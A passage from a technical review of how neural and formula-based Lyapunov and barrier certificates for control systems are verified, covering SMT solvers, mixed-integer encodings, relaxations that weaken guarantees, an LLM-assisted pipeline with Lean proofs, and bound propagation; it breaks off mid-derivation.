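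An "unsat" result covers infinitely many states because the solver reasons about whole regions. For polynomial formulas, the solver Z3 can use cylindrical algebraic decomposition, which divides the space into finitely many cells so that no polynomial in the formula changes sign within a cell. The solver then needs to test only one point per cell. In the earlier example, where dx/dt = −x + x³ and V = x², dV/dt changes sign only at −1 and 1. On the domain |x| ≤ 0.9, the query is unsatisfiable. On |x| ≤ 1.2, the solver can return the counterexample x = 1.1, where dV/dt is about 0.51.

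Unlike Z3, dReal can handle sines, exponentials and the tanh units of many networks. It encloses the possible values of an expression over a box of states, discards boxes that cannot contain a solution, and splits the others. To ensure that the splitting ends, dReal uses a tolerance δ and returns either "unsat" or "δ-sat". "Unsat" is as conclusive as it is from Z3. "δ-sat" means only that a slightly weakened formula has a solution, so the state returned with it may not actually violate the original conditions. A third solver, cvc5, accepts trigonometric functions and does not require bounded variables, but it may run out of time.

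Cao and colleagues ran into all of these limits in the example with the unit-circle barrier, whose derivative contains cos x₁. Z3 and Yices, another solver, do not support cosine. dReal requires finite bounds on every variable, but the problem was posed on the whole plane. cvc5 accepted the query but timed out after 30 seconds. A language model then wrote a proof that the Lean proof checker accepted on the third attempt. The argument takes a few lines by hand, so the solvers failed more because of the problem's form than its difficulty. Across a benchmark of 105 problems, the system verified 81 certificates, including 22 that SMT solvers alone left unresolved.

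### Neural Lyapunov Control and its successors

Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, trained a controller and a neural Lyapunov function together in such a loop. Earlier loops of this kind had used polynomials. The candidates were small tanh networks, and the controllers were almost always linear and started from a standard design for the linearised system. The loss, which they call the Lyapunov risk, is

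(1/N) Σ [max(−V(xᵢ), 0) + max(dV/dt(xᵢ), 0)] + V(0)².

For the check, dReal received the formula

Σ xᵢ² ≥ ε and (V(x) ≤ 0 or dV/dt ≥ 0),

where the sum now runs over the state variables. On an inverted pendulum, the method certified the conditions out to a distance of 6 from the target, whereas the polynomial method had produced an ellipse with diameters of 1.75 and 1.2. In all four examples for which Chang and colleagues give timings, training took far longer than checking.

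Fossil extended the approach to safety. *Fossil 2.0* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) extended it to several combined tasks, such as reaching a goal while avoiding an unsafe set, and added support for the cvc5 solver, discrete-time systems and the joint training of controllers. On one two-variable barrier problem, the success rate rose from 50% with the first version to 100% with the second, and the average time fell from 102 seconds to 14. Checking sometimes takes longer than training. Fossil took 39 seconds on average to certify a region of attraction for one three-variable system, of which training took only 0.03 seconds.

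Researchers have since replaced both the learner and the checker in this loop. Cao and colleagues replace the learner with a language model that receives counterexamples as feedback. For checking, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, recommend bound propagation on graphics processors because SMT and mixed-integer solvers scale poorly. The loop is still in use, though. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (2026) trains on samples, adds diagnostic points to the data and then verifies the candidate.

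### Why the loop may never stop

Nothing guarantees that a loop of this kind ends. The system may not have the property, in which case no certificate exists. Or the system has the property but no network of the chosen shape can prove it. The introductory example in *Fossil 2.0* happens to illustrate this. The system is

dx/dt = y − x³, dy/dt = −x,

and the suggested network has five hidden units that square their inputs, so V can only be a quadratic function. Close to the origin the cubic term is negligible and the state moves in near-perfect circles. A quadratic V that is not constant on those circles must rise somewhere along them, so the only possibility is V = p(x² + y²) with p > 0. Its derivative is −2px⁴, which is zero at every state with x = 0. No quadratic function therefore meets the strict condition, however long the learner trains. If a run accepts one, it has checked only dV/dt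 ≤ 0, and convergence then has to come from LaSalle's theorem. It does here, because a state with x = 0 and y ≠ 0 moves away from that line immediately.

Even when a valid network exists, gradient descent may not find it, because the conditions must hold at infinitely many states and repairing V in one place can break it in another. Learning can also fail because dReal can keep returning spurious counterexamples to a candidate that is already valid. Stronger guarantees exist for narrower problems. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* cites work that learns polynomial control Lyapunov functions from counterexamples and demonstrations, with convergence results that depend on assumptions about the learner and the verifier.

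In practice, users limit the number of rounds. Edwards and colleagues allow 25, or 100 when the task needs two functions, and count the run as a failure after that. They ran each benchmark ten times with different random seeds. Most succeeded in all ten runs, and all but one succeeded in at least seven. The exception succeeded in five. Its starting set consists of separate pieces, and its dynamics have no polynomial Lyapunov function that works over the whole state space.

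A failed run is not evidence that the system is unsafe or unstable, and Edwards and colleagues draw no conclusion from one. If a single solver call times out, the current candidate is neither proved nor refuted. Even a genuine counterexample refutes only the candidate, since another function might still prove the property.

Repeated attempts also do not weaken the evidence if the verifier is sound. A sound verifier never accepts an invalid certificate, so a certificate accepted on the hundredth attempt is as good as one accepted on the first. By contrast, someone who runs a statistical test with a 5% false-positive rate twenty times and reports only the best result will probably report a false positive when there is no real effect. If the verifier has a bug, however, repeated attempts make it more likely that an invalid certificate will be accepted.

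Some procedures stop earlier. *Neural-NPV Control* ends the first of its two training stages when fewer than 1% of the adversarially chosen samples violate the conditions and the store of counterexamples has not grown for 100 rounds. This is a sensible rule for when to move on, but it does not prove that the candidate certificate satisfies the conditions.

### Mixed-integer programming

The other classical way to check a network is to solve an optimisation problem that finds the largest violation of the condition anywhere in the domain. If this maximum is zero or less, the condition holds everywhere in the domain, at least in its non-strict form. For networks of ReLU units, which compute max(0, x), the problem becomes a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), in which the objective and constraints are linear and some variables must be integers.

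Suppose the input x of a ReLU is known to lie between l and u, with l < 0 < u. Then y = max(0, x) holds exactly when some a in {0, 1} satisfies

y ≥ x, y ≥ 0, y ≤ x − l(1 − a), y ≤ ua.

With a = 1, the third constraint becomes y ≤ x, which together with y ≥ x gives y = x. This is possible only if x ≥ 0. With a = 0, the fourth becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0 and x ≤ 0, and the third becomes y ≤ x − l, which holds because x ≥ l. The variable a therefore indicates whether the unit is on or off. If the bounds l and u are wider than necessary, the encoding is still correct but solving takes more computation. If they are too narrow, the program excludes real states without warning and the proof is invalid.

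Each ReLU that is on in some parts of the domain and off in others needs one such variable, and n of these variables allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. The solver avoids trying them all by relaxing the whole-number requirement, which gives an upper bound on the violation for a whole family of combinations. It can discard a family when this bound is no higher than a violation it has already found, but its running time is still exponential in n in the worst case.

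Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021) used this encoding in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* to learn a neural controller and a neural Lyapunov function together for discrete-time systems. The next state is part of the condition, so the dynamics must be piecewise linear too. The equations of a pendulum or a quadrotor are not piecewise linear, so Dai and colleagues first fitted another network to simulated motion, and the proof applies to that network rather than to the original equations.

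Once a box of states has passed the check, another MILP finds the smallest value ρ that V takes on the edge of the box. The estimated region of attraction is the part of the box where V is below ρ. A discrete-time system could still jump out of the box, so Li and colleagues also require the next state to lie in the box.

An optimiser has an advantage over an SMT solver in the loop because it returns the worst counterexample and usually several others found during the search. Dai and colleagues tried adding these counterexamples to the training set, and also tried a direct method that keeps no training set and adjusts the weights to reduce the largest violation. On a pendulum, adding counterexamples took 8 seconds and the direct method took 224. On a quadrotor with 12 state variables, the direct method took about 66 hours, while adding counterexamples had not finished after five days. Dai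 and colleagues suspect that the network overfitted to the few counterexamples it had, so that repairs in one place caused violations elsewhere, but they averaged only three runs on this system and call the comparison inconclusive. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (2023) keeps the MILP verifier and adds an approximate, gradient-based search for violations during training, which takes less computation.

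### Why the origin is difficult

A one-dimensional system is enough to show a problem that affects every numerical verifier. Let the next state be x⁺ = 0.5x, and let V(x) = |x|, which is a network of two ReLUs:

V(x) = p + q, with p = max(0, x) and q = max(0, −x).

For the next state, V(x⁺) = r + s, with r = max(0, 0.5x) and s = max(0, −0.5x). On the domain from −1 to 1, the constraints for p are

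p ≥ x, p ≥ 0, p ≤ x + 1 − a, p ≤ a,

and those for q, r and s follow the same pattern. The solver maximises r + s − p − q, which is V(x⁺) − V(x) = −0.5|x|. The maximum is 0, at x = 0.

V is a valid Lyapunov function here because it halves at every step, but a maximum of 0 for V(x⁺) − V(x) does not prove the strict decrease away from the origin that the theorem requires. For the system x⁺ = x, which never moves, the difference is 0 everywhere, so its maximum is also 0. Adding the constraint x ≠ 0 doesn't help, because a MILP solver cannot handle strict inequalities.

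Dai and colleagues solve this by demanding a decrease in proportion to V:

V(x⁺) − V(x) ≤ −ε₂V(x), with ε₂ > 0.

With ε₂ = 0.1, the solver maximises V(x⁺) − V(x) + 0.1V(x). For the converging system this is −0.4|x|. The maximum is still 0, but it now proves that V falls by at least 10% at every step. For the system that stands still, the expression is 0.1|x|, and the solver returns a violation of 0.1 at x = 1 or x = −1.

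The condition V(x) > 0 needs similar treatment. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and the origin most likely lies inside one of the linear pieces, not on a crease between them. If V is zero at the origin and has a nonzero slope there, it is negative on one side. Dai and colleagues therefore add a multiple of the L1 distance from the origin (the sum of absolute values), which creates a crease at the origin, where V must have its minimum. They then check that V is at least a fixed fraction of the added term. According to *PolarNet* (2026), several other designs make V positive by construction, so the verifier only has to check that V decreases.

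These remedies are exact in theory, but a solver that uses floating-point arithmetic may return 10⁻⁹ instead of 0, so someone has to decide whether that counts as a violation. In Li and colleagues' introductory discrete-time example, the user accepts any value below 10⁻⁶.

dReal has the same difficulty with smooth functions. For dV/dt = −2x²(1 − x²), a tolerance of δ = 0.01 amounts roughly to a search for states where dV/dt ≥ −0.01. Every state within about 0.07 of the origin qualifies, so dReal can report "δ-sat" for a correct Lyapunov function indefinitely. A smaller δ shrinks this zone but never removes it, because dV/dt tends to zero at the target.

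The formula in *Neural Lyapunov Control* begins with Σ xᵢ² ≥ ε, which removes a ball around the origin from the check. Fossil does the same when it uses dReal but not when it uses Z3, which can decide the exact polynomial condition. *Neural Lyapunov Control* describes the ball as tiny and deviations inside it as physically insignificant. In the paper's final checks, ε was 0.04 for the pendulum and 0.01 for the other systems, giving radii of 0.2 and 0.1. For a two-link robot, the conditions were certified only out to a distance of 0.5, so the excluded ball had a fifth of the radius of the whole region. Whether this matters depends on the robot's task, and a safety case would have to justify the exclusion.

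Leaving out the ball also changes what the certificate proves. Li and colleagues state the result for continuous time with two levels, c₁ < c₂. If V decreases at a rate proportional to its value wherever it lies between c₁ and c₂, and no trajectory can leave through the edge of the box, then every trajectory that starts with V ≤ c₂ reaches the set where V ≤ c₁ in finite time and stays there. This proves that the system gets close to the target and stays close, but not that it converges, since it might circle the target forever at a small distance. That is often enough for a drone that has to hover within a few centimetres of a point. An engineer who needs convergence can usually prove it separately from the linearised dynamics, provided that the second proof covers the whole inner set.

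For a Lyapunov function, the margin in the derivative condition must fall to zero at the target state. A barrier certificate mostly avoids this problem because its derivative condition applies at the boundary of the safe set, where the system is normally still moving, and no point in the domain forces the margin to zero.

### ReLU barriers in continuous time

ReLU barriers pose a problem in continuous time, where the conditions include the barrier's gradient. A ReLU network's gradient is undefined where its linear pieces meet, so Chang and colleagues chose tanh units instead. The problem doesn't arise in discrete time because the conditions there compare only the barrier's values.

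A common shortcut is to treat the slope of max(0, x) as a step function, 0 on one side and 1 on the other, with some fixed value at x = 0. Ren, Xue and colleagues, in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2026), object that this assumption is not rigorous, and a short example shows how it can go wrong. The network

h(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, −x)

is simply h(x) = x, written with two ReLUs. Its safe side is x ≥ 0 and its boundary is x = 0, exactly where both units have their crease. If the software sets the slope of a ReLU at zero to 0, as common machine-learning libraries do, the computed slope of h at the boundary is 0 instead of 1. The computed rate of change of h is then 0 for any dynamics whatever. A check for dh/dt ≥ 0 on the boundary would pass even for dx/dt = −1, which carries the state straight out of the safe set.

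Ren and colleagues avoid slopes at creases altogether. A ReLU network divides the state space into regions with flat sides, and within region i it is a linear function, h(x) = wᵢ · x + bᵢ. They call a region valid if the boundary of the safe set passes through its interior or runs along one of its sides. They prove that trajectories cannot leave the safe set if and only if, in every valid region,

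wᵢ · f(x) ≥ 0 at every boundary state x in that region.

Where several regions meet, the state must satisfy the inequality for each valid region. In the example, both x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0 are valid regions with w = 1. For dx/dt = −1, the product of w and dx/dt is −1, so the check correctly fails.

The inequality is not strict, although the barrier conditions for smooth functions needed a strict one to exclude functions whose slope vanishes on the boundary. Ren and colleagues assume that h is zero exactly on the boundary of the safe set and positive inside it. In a valid region, h is therefore a sloping plane, so wᵢ cannot be zero.

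Zhang and colleagues published an earlier exact condition in 2023 that also avoids the step-function assumption, but it requires a separate check for every combination of regions that meet at the boundary. If ten regions share a point, there are 1,023 combinations, whereas the new condition involves at most ten regions. The algorithm finds a first valid region by repeatedly halving a line between a starting state and an unsafe state. It then moves to neighbouring regions through shared sides until it finds no new ones. This reaches the whole boundary only if the boundary is connected.

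The words "if and only if" make it possible to refute candidates as well as verify them. With a condition that is merely sufficient, a violation might mean that the barrier is wrong or that the condition is too demanding. With an exact one, a single boundary state where wᵢ · f(x) is negative proves that trajectories can leave the safe set. For nonlinear systems, Ren and colleagues first run an ordinary numerical minimiser on each region. It may miss the true minimum, but any negative value it finds at a boundary state is enough to refute the candidate. If it finds none, dReal receives the query

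wᵢ · x + bᵢ = 0 and x in region i and wᵢ · f(x) < 0,

and "unsat" for every region proves that trajectories stay in the safe set. Similar queries cover the starting and unsafe sets. If dReal returns "δ-sat" for any region, the result is inconclusive.

Ren and colleagues tested 24 candidate barriers on four systems with two to six state variables. Their method verified 17 and refuted seven, in times ranging from four seconds to almost nine hours. Zhang and colleagues' method verified five of the 24, assuming its optimiser found the true optimum each time. For the other 19, it returned "unknown" or ran out of memory. It gave no indication that the seven refuted barriers were wrong, so an engineer could not have told whether to retrain the network or use a more powerful computer.

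## Whether accepted certificates meet the exact conditions

When a paper reports a verified certificate, a solver may have proved the theorem's inequalities at every state in the domain, or only something slightly weaker. Cao and colleagues list the usual relaxations: leaving out a ball around the target, replacing sines and exponentials with Taylor polynomials, and accepting answers that are correct only up to a numerical tolerance. A relaxed check can still prove something useful, but a safety case can then claim only the weaker result.

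### Leaving out a ball around the target

Many tools check dV/dt < 0 only outside a small ball around the target, because the margin in this inequality shrinks to zero at the target. *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (2022) also gives a theoretical reason for the ball. If a system has a Lyapunov function, then for any neighbourhood of the origin, however small, some network meets the conditions everywhere outside it. Because this result leaves out the origin itself, it supports only "practical stability", meaning that the state ends up in a small set around the target and stays there.

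A system with one state variable shows the difference. Take

dx/dt = 0.01x − x³, with V = x² and dV/dt = 2x²(0.01 − x²).

A solver that checks only the states with 0.2 ≤ |x| ≤ 1 accepts V, because dV/dt is negative at all of them. This proves that the state ends up within 0.2 of the target. But the state never converges to the target unless it starts there, because every other trajectory settles at 0.1 or −0.1.

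With more variables, the set that traps the state can be much larger than the ball. Let V = x² + 100y² and leave a ball of radius ε out of the check. V can be as high as 100ε² on the ball, so a trajectory may leave the ball at that value and then drift almost as far as x = 10ε while V falls. The check shows that the state stays in the smallest sublevel set that contains the ball, provided that this set lies inside the domain. A safety case should therefore quote the size of the sublevel set.

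Cao and colleagues found that in an example from *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*, the system cannot rest at its target, the origin, under the published controller. The dynamics are dx₁/dt = sin x₂ and dx₂/dt = u − cos x₂/(1 − x₁). At the origin the second equation becomes dx₂/dt = u − 1, so the system can rest there only if u = 1, but the controller gives a different value. The dReal check did not detect this because it covered only states at distances between 0.1 and 0.8 from the origin. A single evaluation of the dynamics at the origin would have revealed the problem.

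A second proof for the inside of the excluded ball can restore the full guarantee. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) does this for systems that are exactly linear near the target, with x⁺ = Ax. An optimiser proves that trajectories reach the ball, and they converge from there if all eigenvalues of A have magnitude below 1. The ball has to be small enough that trajectories starting in it stay where x⁺ = Ax holds, because the state of a stable linear system can move away from the target before converging to it.

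For nonlinear systems, one solution is to replace the inequality with one whose margin does not vanish at the origin. In the earlier example, dx/dt = −x + x³ with V = x², we have dV/dt = −2x² + 2x⁴. To prove convergence near the origin, it is enough that 2x⁴ ≤ rx² for some r below 2. Both sides are zero at x = 0, and *LyZNet* (2024), which describes a software tool for neural Lyapunov functions, notes that dReal returns a counterexample close to the origin for inequalities of this form. *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* (2023) avoids this with the mean value theorem, which uses a function's slope to bound its change. The slope of x³ is 3x², so |x³| is at most 3x²·|x|, and it is enough to check that 6x² ≤ r, which holds at the origin with a margin of r.

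With r = 1.9, it holds for |x| up to 0.56. From there to |x| = 0.99, dV/dt is at most −0.039, so a solver with a tolerance of 0.01 can confirm that it is negative. Together the two checks prove the strict conditions on the whole interval. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) also splits the verification this way, to keep numerical artefacts near the origin out of the main check.

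Neural certificates can meet the strict conditions. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) builds the network around a simpler function that already has a proof, which makes the network positive everywhere except at the target. An analytic bound covers the states near the target, and dReal or the bound-propagation tool α,β-CROWN checks the rest. Together, these steps show that the system converges to the target itself from every state in the sublevel set.

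Leaving out a whole condition is more dangerous than leaving out a region. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) gives the example x⁺ = 2x, a system that doubles its distance from the origin at every step but still passes a local test that V decreases if V has its maximum at the origin. With V(x) = −x², for instance, V(2x) − V(x) = −3x², which is negative everywhere except at the origin. The test omits the condition that V be positive, so finding a solution that passes it does not by itself certify stability.

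### Replacing sines with polynomials

*BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) provides 100 control problems for testing whether language models can find barrier certificates. Its verifier tests each candidate on 5,000 sampled states and then chooses an SMT solver. Some of these solvers can't handle sines or exponentials, so the verifier replaces them with Taylor approximations "when necessary". In those cases, the solver's proof is about the polynomial system, which may behave differently from the original.

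For example, take dx/dt = −sin x on the domain |x| ≤ 4, again with V = x². The fifth-order Taylor polynomial of sin x is

p(x) = x − x³/6 + x⁵/120,

which has the same sign as x everywhere. The polynomial system dx/dt = −p(x) therefore passes every Lyapunov condition, and the certificate appears to prove convergence to zero from the whole domain. The true system has another resting point at π, about 3.14. Starting from 3.5, it moves away from zero and settles at 2π.

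Tracking the approximation error prevents this. The difference between sin x and p(x) is at most |x|⁷/5040, so the solver can treat the error as an extra variable within that bound and check the condition for all its values. At x = 3.5 the bound is 1.28 and p(x) is only 0.73, so the check fails, as it should. On |x| ≤ 2 the bound never exceeds 0.026 and the check succeeds, which proves the condition for sin x itself.

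A certificate verified with a Taylor approximation can still be correct for the exact dynamics. For example, Cao and colleagues report that the solvers used Taylor approximations to verify a BarrierBench problem with four state variables and a sine in its dynamics. The language model proposed linear controllers, one of them with an added sine term, and the barrier B = x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + x₄² − 4, where B ≤ 0 is the safe side. One can show by hand, without a Taylor approximation, that dB/dt is below −21 everywhere on the boundary, using only the exact fact that |sin x₁| ≤ |x₁|.

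### Tolerances and δ-sat answers

A small tolerance can add up over time. Suppose a discrete-time check accepts V(x⁺) − V(x) ≤ 10⁻⁶ where the theorem requires a strict decrease. If the controller acts 100 times a second, V could rise by more than 8 in a day without violating the relaxed condition. The same tolerance does little harm if the condition also requires a proportional decrease. If V(x⁺) ≤ 0.9V(x) + 10⁻⁶ at every step, V eventually falls to about 10⁻⁵ or below and stays there, which proves convergence to a small set.

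Some tolerances make the check stricter than the theorem requires. A reinforcement-learning method by Zou and colleagues requires dV/dt to be below about −0.000006, while the theorem requires only a negative value. The stricter check is sound wherever the tool applies it, but the tool does not check a ball of radius 0.05.

*δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) introduced the answer "δ-sat" because no algorithm can decide every formula that contains sines. The paper rewrites each formula as a set of equations f(x) = 0, with extra variables to express inequalities, and defines the formula's δ-weakening by replacing each equation with |f(x)| ≤ δ. On a bounded domain, an algorithm can always correctly report either that the original formula has no solution ("unsat") or that its δ-weakening has one ("δ-sat"). If both are true, it may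 give either answer. When the formula says that some state violates a certificate's conditions, "unsat" is an exact proof that the certificate meets them, whatever the value of δ. "δ-sat" means that some state violates the conditions or comes within about δ of doing so, so a pipeline that counts it as a success has not verified the certificate.

Gao and colleagues argue that "δ-sat" is a useful warning, because a system that a tiny perturbation would make unsafe is hardly safe in practice. This argument works well for barrier certificates, whose derivative condition should hold with a margin, but not for Lyapunov functions, because even a correct one triggers the warning at the target state. Retrying with a smaller δ, as they recommend for theorem proving, does not remove the warning.

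In the runs by Cao and colleagues, dReal returned "δ-sat" for eight conditions that Lean later proved. A pipeline that rejects every certificate with a "δ-sat" result will therefore discard correct ones. These eight conditions don't show how often a "δ-sat" condition is true, because they all belong to certificates that eventually passed every check.

### Five pipelines under strict conditions

Cao and colleagues measured how much these relaxations matter. They collected 233 problems from fifteen papers and BarrierBench, removed duplicates, close variants and problems that were trivial or out of scope, and restated the remaining 80 with strict conditions. For example, in a typical stability problem from the Fossil papers, the original check began 0.01 or 0.1 away from the target, and the new version includes the target. They then added 25 harder problems, 18 of which have at least five state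 variables, to form DynaCertBench, a benchmark of 105 problems.

They then ran five existing pipelines on the problems each one supports, 51 in total, with a limit of 2,400 seconds per problem. The pipelines were Fossil 2.0; the method by Zou and colleagues, which produces formulas and checks them with dReal; a polynomial search that uses Z3; a method that trains neural control barrier functions and checks them by bound propagation; and SynNLF, which learns polynomial Lyapunov functions and checks them by sum-of-squares optimisation. Each pipeline first verified certificates under its own conditions. The same type of verifier then rechecked the accepted certificates with no excluded regions or tolerances.

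| Pipeline | Problems tried | Verified under its own conditions | Passed the strict recheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial search, Z3 | 8 | 0 | – |
| Fossil 2.0, SMT | 49 | 8 | 5 |
| Neural control barrier functions, bound propagation | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Reinforcement learning, dReal | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| SynNLF, sum of squares | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| At least one pipeline | 51 | 19 | 11 |

Two pipelines verified the same problem, so the individual rows add up to one more than the last row.

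The recheck returned "δ-sat" for four of the eight failed certificates, three from Fossil and the one from reinforcement learning. The other four, all from SynNLF, failed the sum-of-squares recheck. SynNLF's solver uses floating-point arithmetic and its released code includes a derivative offset of 0.0005, so its acceptance of a certificate under its own settings is not an exact algebraic proof.

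The failed rechecks don't show that the eight systems are unstable or unsafe. Even a correct Lyapunov function would be expected to give a "δ-sat" result once the ball is back in the domain, and Cao and colleagues also treat indecisive sum-of-squares results as inconclusive. Their system, LLM2Cert, found strictly verified certificates for 17 of the 19 problems that the pipelines had verified, so it must have succeeded on at least six of the eight where the recheck failed. It may, however, have chosen a different controller where the problem allowed one.

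All four certificates from bound propagation passed. A barrier has no point at which its margin must vanish, and bound propagation produces guaranteed bounds, so there was less reason to relax the conditions. But four is a very small sample, and the recheck also used bound propagation. Vertovec and Abate are authors of both this method and LLM2Cert. Abate also co-wrote Fossil, and three of its eight certificates did not pass, so the study is not the work of a rival group.

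The figure of 11 out of 19 isn't an estimate for the whole literature either. Fossil verified only 8 of 49 problems here, whereas it succeeded on nearly all the benchmarks in its own papers, perhaps because these problems were harder or its settings suited them less. The recheck does show that a reader can't infer strict verification from the word "verified" in a paper, and has to find out which region, dynamics and tolerance the solver was given.

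### Formulas from a language model

LLM2Cert avoids the relaxations by keeping the theorem fixed and changing the method of proof. A language model proposes a formula for the certificate and, where needed, one for the controller. The software derives one proof obligation from each condition of the theorem and tests the obligations on sampled states. SMT solvers try the obligations they can handle, and a language model writes Lean proofs for the others. The statement must stay the same throughout, and the software rejects any proof with a gap or an added axiom. If a proof fails or a solver finds a counterexample, the model can propose a new certificate, up to five in total.

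The 81 problems that LLM2Cert verified are 66 of the 80 from the literature and 15 of the 25 that Cao and colleagues added. The model's first proposals, without feedback, accounted for 63. Of the 81 systems, 41 are polynomial and 40 are not, and the two kinds of verifier did very differently on them:

| Verifier | Polynomial systems | Non-polynomial systems |
|---|---|---|
| SMT solvers only | 41 of 41 | 18 of 40 |
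| Lean only | 30 of 41 | 34 of 40 |
| Both | 41 of 41 | 40 of 40 |

The solvers verified 58 of the 81 certificates within 30 seconds per obligation, and only one more when allowed 15 minutes. Verification took about four minutes on average for a non-polynomial system, because Lean proofs are slow to find, and less than three seconds for a polynomial one. Attempts at the 24 unsolved problems mostly ended because time ran out or the model's output was unusable.

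The BarrierBench problem with the unit-circle barrier, B = 1 − x₁² − x₂², shows what an exact proof adds. The original solvers relied on Taylor approximations, but Cao and colleagues kept the cosine. They also limited both control inputs to between −1 and 1. The proposed inputs, −x₁/(1 + x₁²) and −x₂/(1 + x₂²), never exceed 1/2 in absolute value. SMT solvers confirmed the input limits and the conditions on the starting and unsafe sets, which left only the condition that dB/dt be positive on the circle to prove.

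The first two Lean attempts failed because the model cited a theorem by an incomplete name and then misapplied another. The third proof gives the same bound as the earlier hand calculation, dB/dt ≥ 1 − 7/10 = 3/10. This bound requires only one fact about the cosine, that it is never below −1, so the proof needs no Taylor approximation or bound on the state space.

### Formulas or networks as evidence

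A reviewer can check a short formula without trusting the software that found it, which is an advantage in a safety case. In one discrete-time BarrierBench problem, each step takes the state (x₁, x₂) to (−0.01x₂, 0.01x₁), and the proposed barrier is the circle x₁² + x₂² = 0.5. The value of x₁² + x₂² is at most 0.4625 for starting states and at least 0.5625 for unsafe states, so the circle separates the two sets. Every step brings the state closer to the origin, so no trajectory can cross the circle outwards. An engineer can confirm this in a minute and could repeat the check years later without the original tools, which nobody can do with the weights of a network.

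But easy problems also have simple certificates. Cao and colleagues discarded 54 of the 100 BarrierBench problems because, for example, the controller cancelled the difficult terms or the additional variables hardly interacted. In the four-variable problem with the sine, every state variable has its own unlimited control input, which few real machines have. The 90% success rate that Taheri and colleagues reported with Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, is therefore weak evidence of how often short formulas exist for realistic systems. LLM2Cert's results are better evidence for such formulas, since it solved 8 of the 10 problems that BarrierBench's own method had not solved, and 8 of 14 new problems with five to ten coupled variables.

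The recheck does not suggest that explicit formulas are inherently more trustworthy than networks. SynNLF and the reinforcement-learning method both produce formulas, and only three of their eight certificates passed. Fossil and the bound-propagation method train networks, and nine of their twelve passed, although some Fossil networks are equivalent to polynomials. A network with thousands of weights proves safety as conclusively as a circle does, provided a sound verifier has proved that it meets the exact conditions.

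Networks may also certify larger regions than formulas do. LLM2Cert looks for a certificate that covers a region fixed in advance, whereas many neural methods train for the largest region they can certify. If a formula certifies a drone within one metre of its hover point and a network certifies it within three, the network may be the only one that covers the drone's actual use. Under their own conditions, the pipelines also verified two problems that LLM2Cert could not solve, which Cao and colleagues take as a reason to combine the approaches.

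For a learning system, the form of the controller matters as much as the form of the certificate. LLM2Cert usually proposes a controller short enough to write on one line, which keeps the closed loop simple enough to analyze in Lean. If the deployed controller has to be a neural network, its weights appear in dB/dt even when the barrier B is a circle. The proof then has to cover the whole network, so only part of the safety argument is readable even if the barrier is simple.

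## How far verification scales

Most modern verifiers cut the domain into small regions and prove the condition on each one, so the running time is roughly the number of regions multiplied by the time per region. The size of the network mainly affects the time per region. The nonlinearity of the dynamics determines how small the regions must be for the proof to succeed, and the number of state variables determines how many regions of that size the domain contains. Halving a box along every dimension gives 4 boxes with two state variables, 64 with six and 4,096 with twelve. A claim such as "verified in eight dimensions" therefore means little without details of the network and the dynamics.

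### Linear bounds on a small function

SMT and mixed-integer solvers reason exactly about every unit of a network. Linear bound propagation gives up some exactness for speed. The verifier α,β-CROWN, the subject of the tutorial by Li and colleagues, uses it to prove that F(x) > 0 at every state in a box, where F can combine a controller, the dynamics and a certificate. Take

F(x) = 0.3 + p − q, with p = max(0, x) and q = max(0, 2x − 1),

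on −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, where the true minimum of F is 0.3.

The crudest method bounds p and q separately. Both lie between 0 and 1, so F ≥ 0.3 + 0 − 1 = −0.7, which proves nothing. This bound combines the smallest p with the largest q, but these can't occur at the same x, because p is 0 only when x ≤ 0 and q is 1 only when x = 1.

Linear bounds keep the dependence on x. If the input y of a ReLU lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, then

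αy ≤ max(0, y) ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. The upper bound is the straight line joining the two ends of the graph. For p this gives p ≥ αx. For q, the input 2x − 1 runs from −3 to 1, so q ≤ (x + 1)/2. Substituting both gives

F(x) ≥ 0.3 + αx − (x + 1)/2 = −0.2 + (α − 0.5)x.

A linear function has its minimum over a box at a corner, so the verifier can compute it directly, without a search. With α = 0 or α = 1 the minimum is −0.7 again, but with α = 0.5 it is −0.2. The "α" in the tool's name refers to such slopes, which the tool can tune to tighten the bound. In a deep network, the verifier applies the same substitution through all the layers, mostly by matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do quickly.

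### Branch and bound

A lower bound of −0.2 leaves open whether F is ever negative, so the verifier splits the domain at x = 0 and bounds F on each half. On −1 ≤ x ≤ 0, both ReLUs output 0, so F = 0.3. On 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, p equals x and the input of the second ReLU runs from −1 to 1, so q ≤ x and F ≥ 0.3 + x − x = 0.3. F is therefore at least 0.3 on both halves, which completes the proof.

Branch and bound repeats this step, splitting only the regions where the bounds are inconclusive. According to the tutorial, a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of regions at once. The method is slow where a condition holds by a small margin, because the regions there have to be tiny. Bhave and Khound (2026), in *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure*, measure this effect for a neural barrier that keeps a point mass away from obstacles. Bound propagation certified 35.1% of the boxes they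 sampled with side 0.1, and 99.6% of those with side 0.00125. The barrier's four-dimensional domain would hold about 10¹⁴ of the smaller boxes, and they checked only a random sample.

### Products and gradients in continuous time

A discrete-time condition compares the values of V at two states, so bounds on V are enough to check it. The continuous-time conditions contain dV/dt or dB/dt, which is the sum, over all directions, of the certificate's slope times the state's speed in that direction. The slope and speed both vary with x, so the product of their linear bounds is not linear.

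McCormick relaxation replaces each product with linear bounds. If a is at most a₁ and b is at least b₀, then (a₁ − a)(b − b₀) ≥ 0, and multiplying out gives

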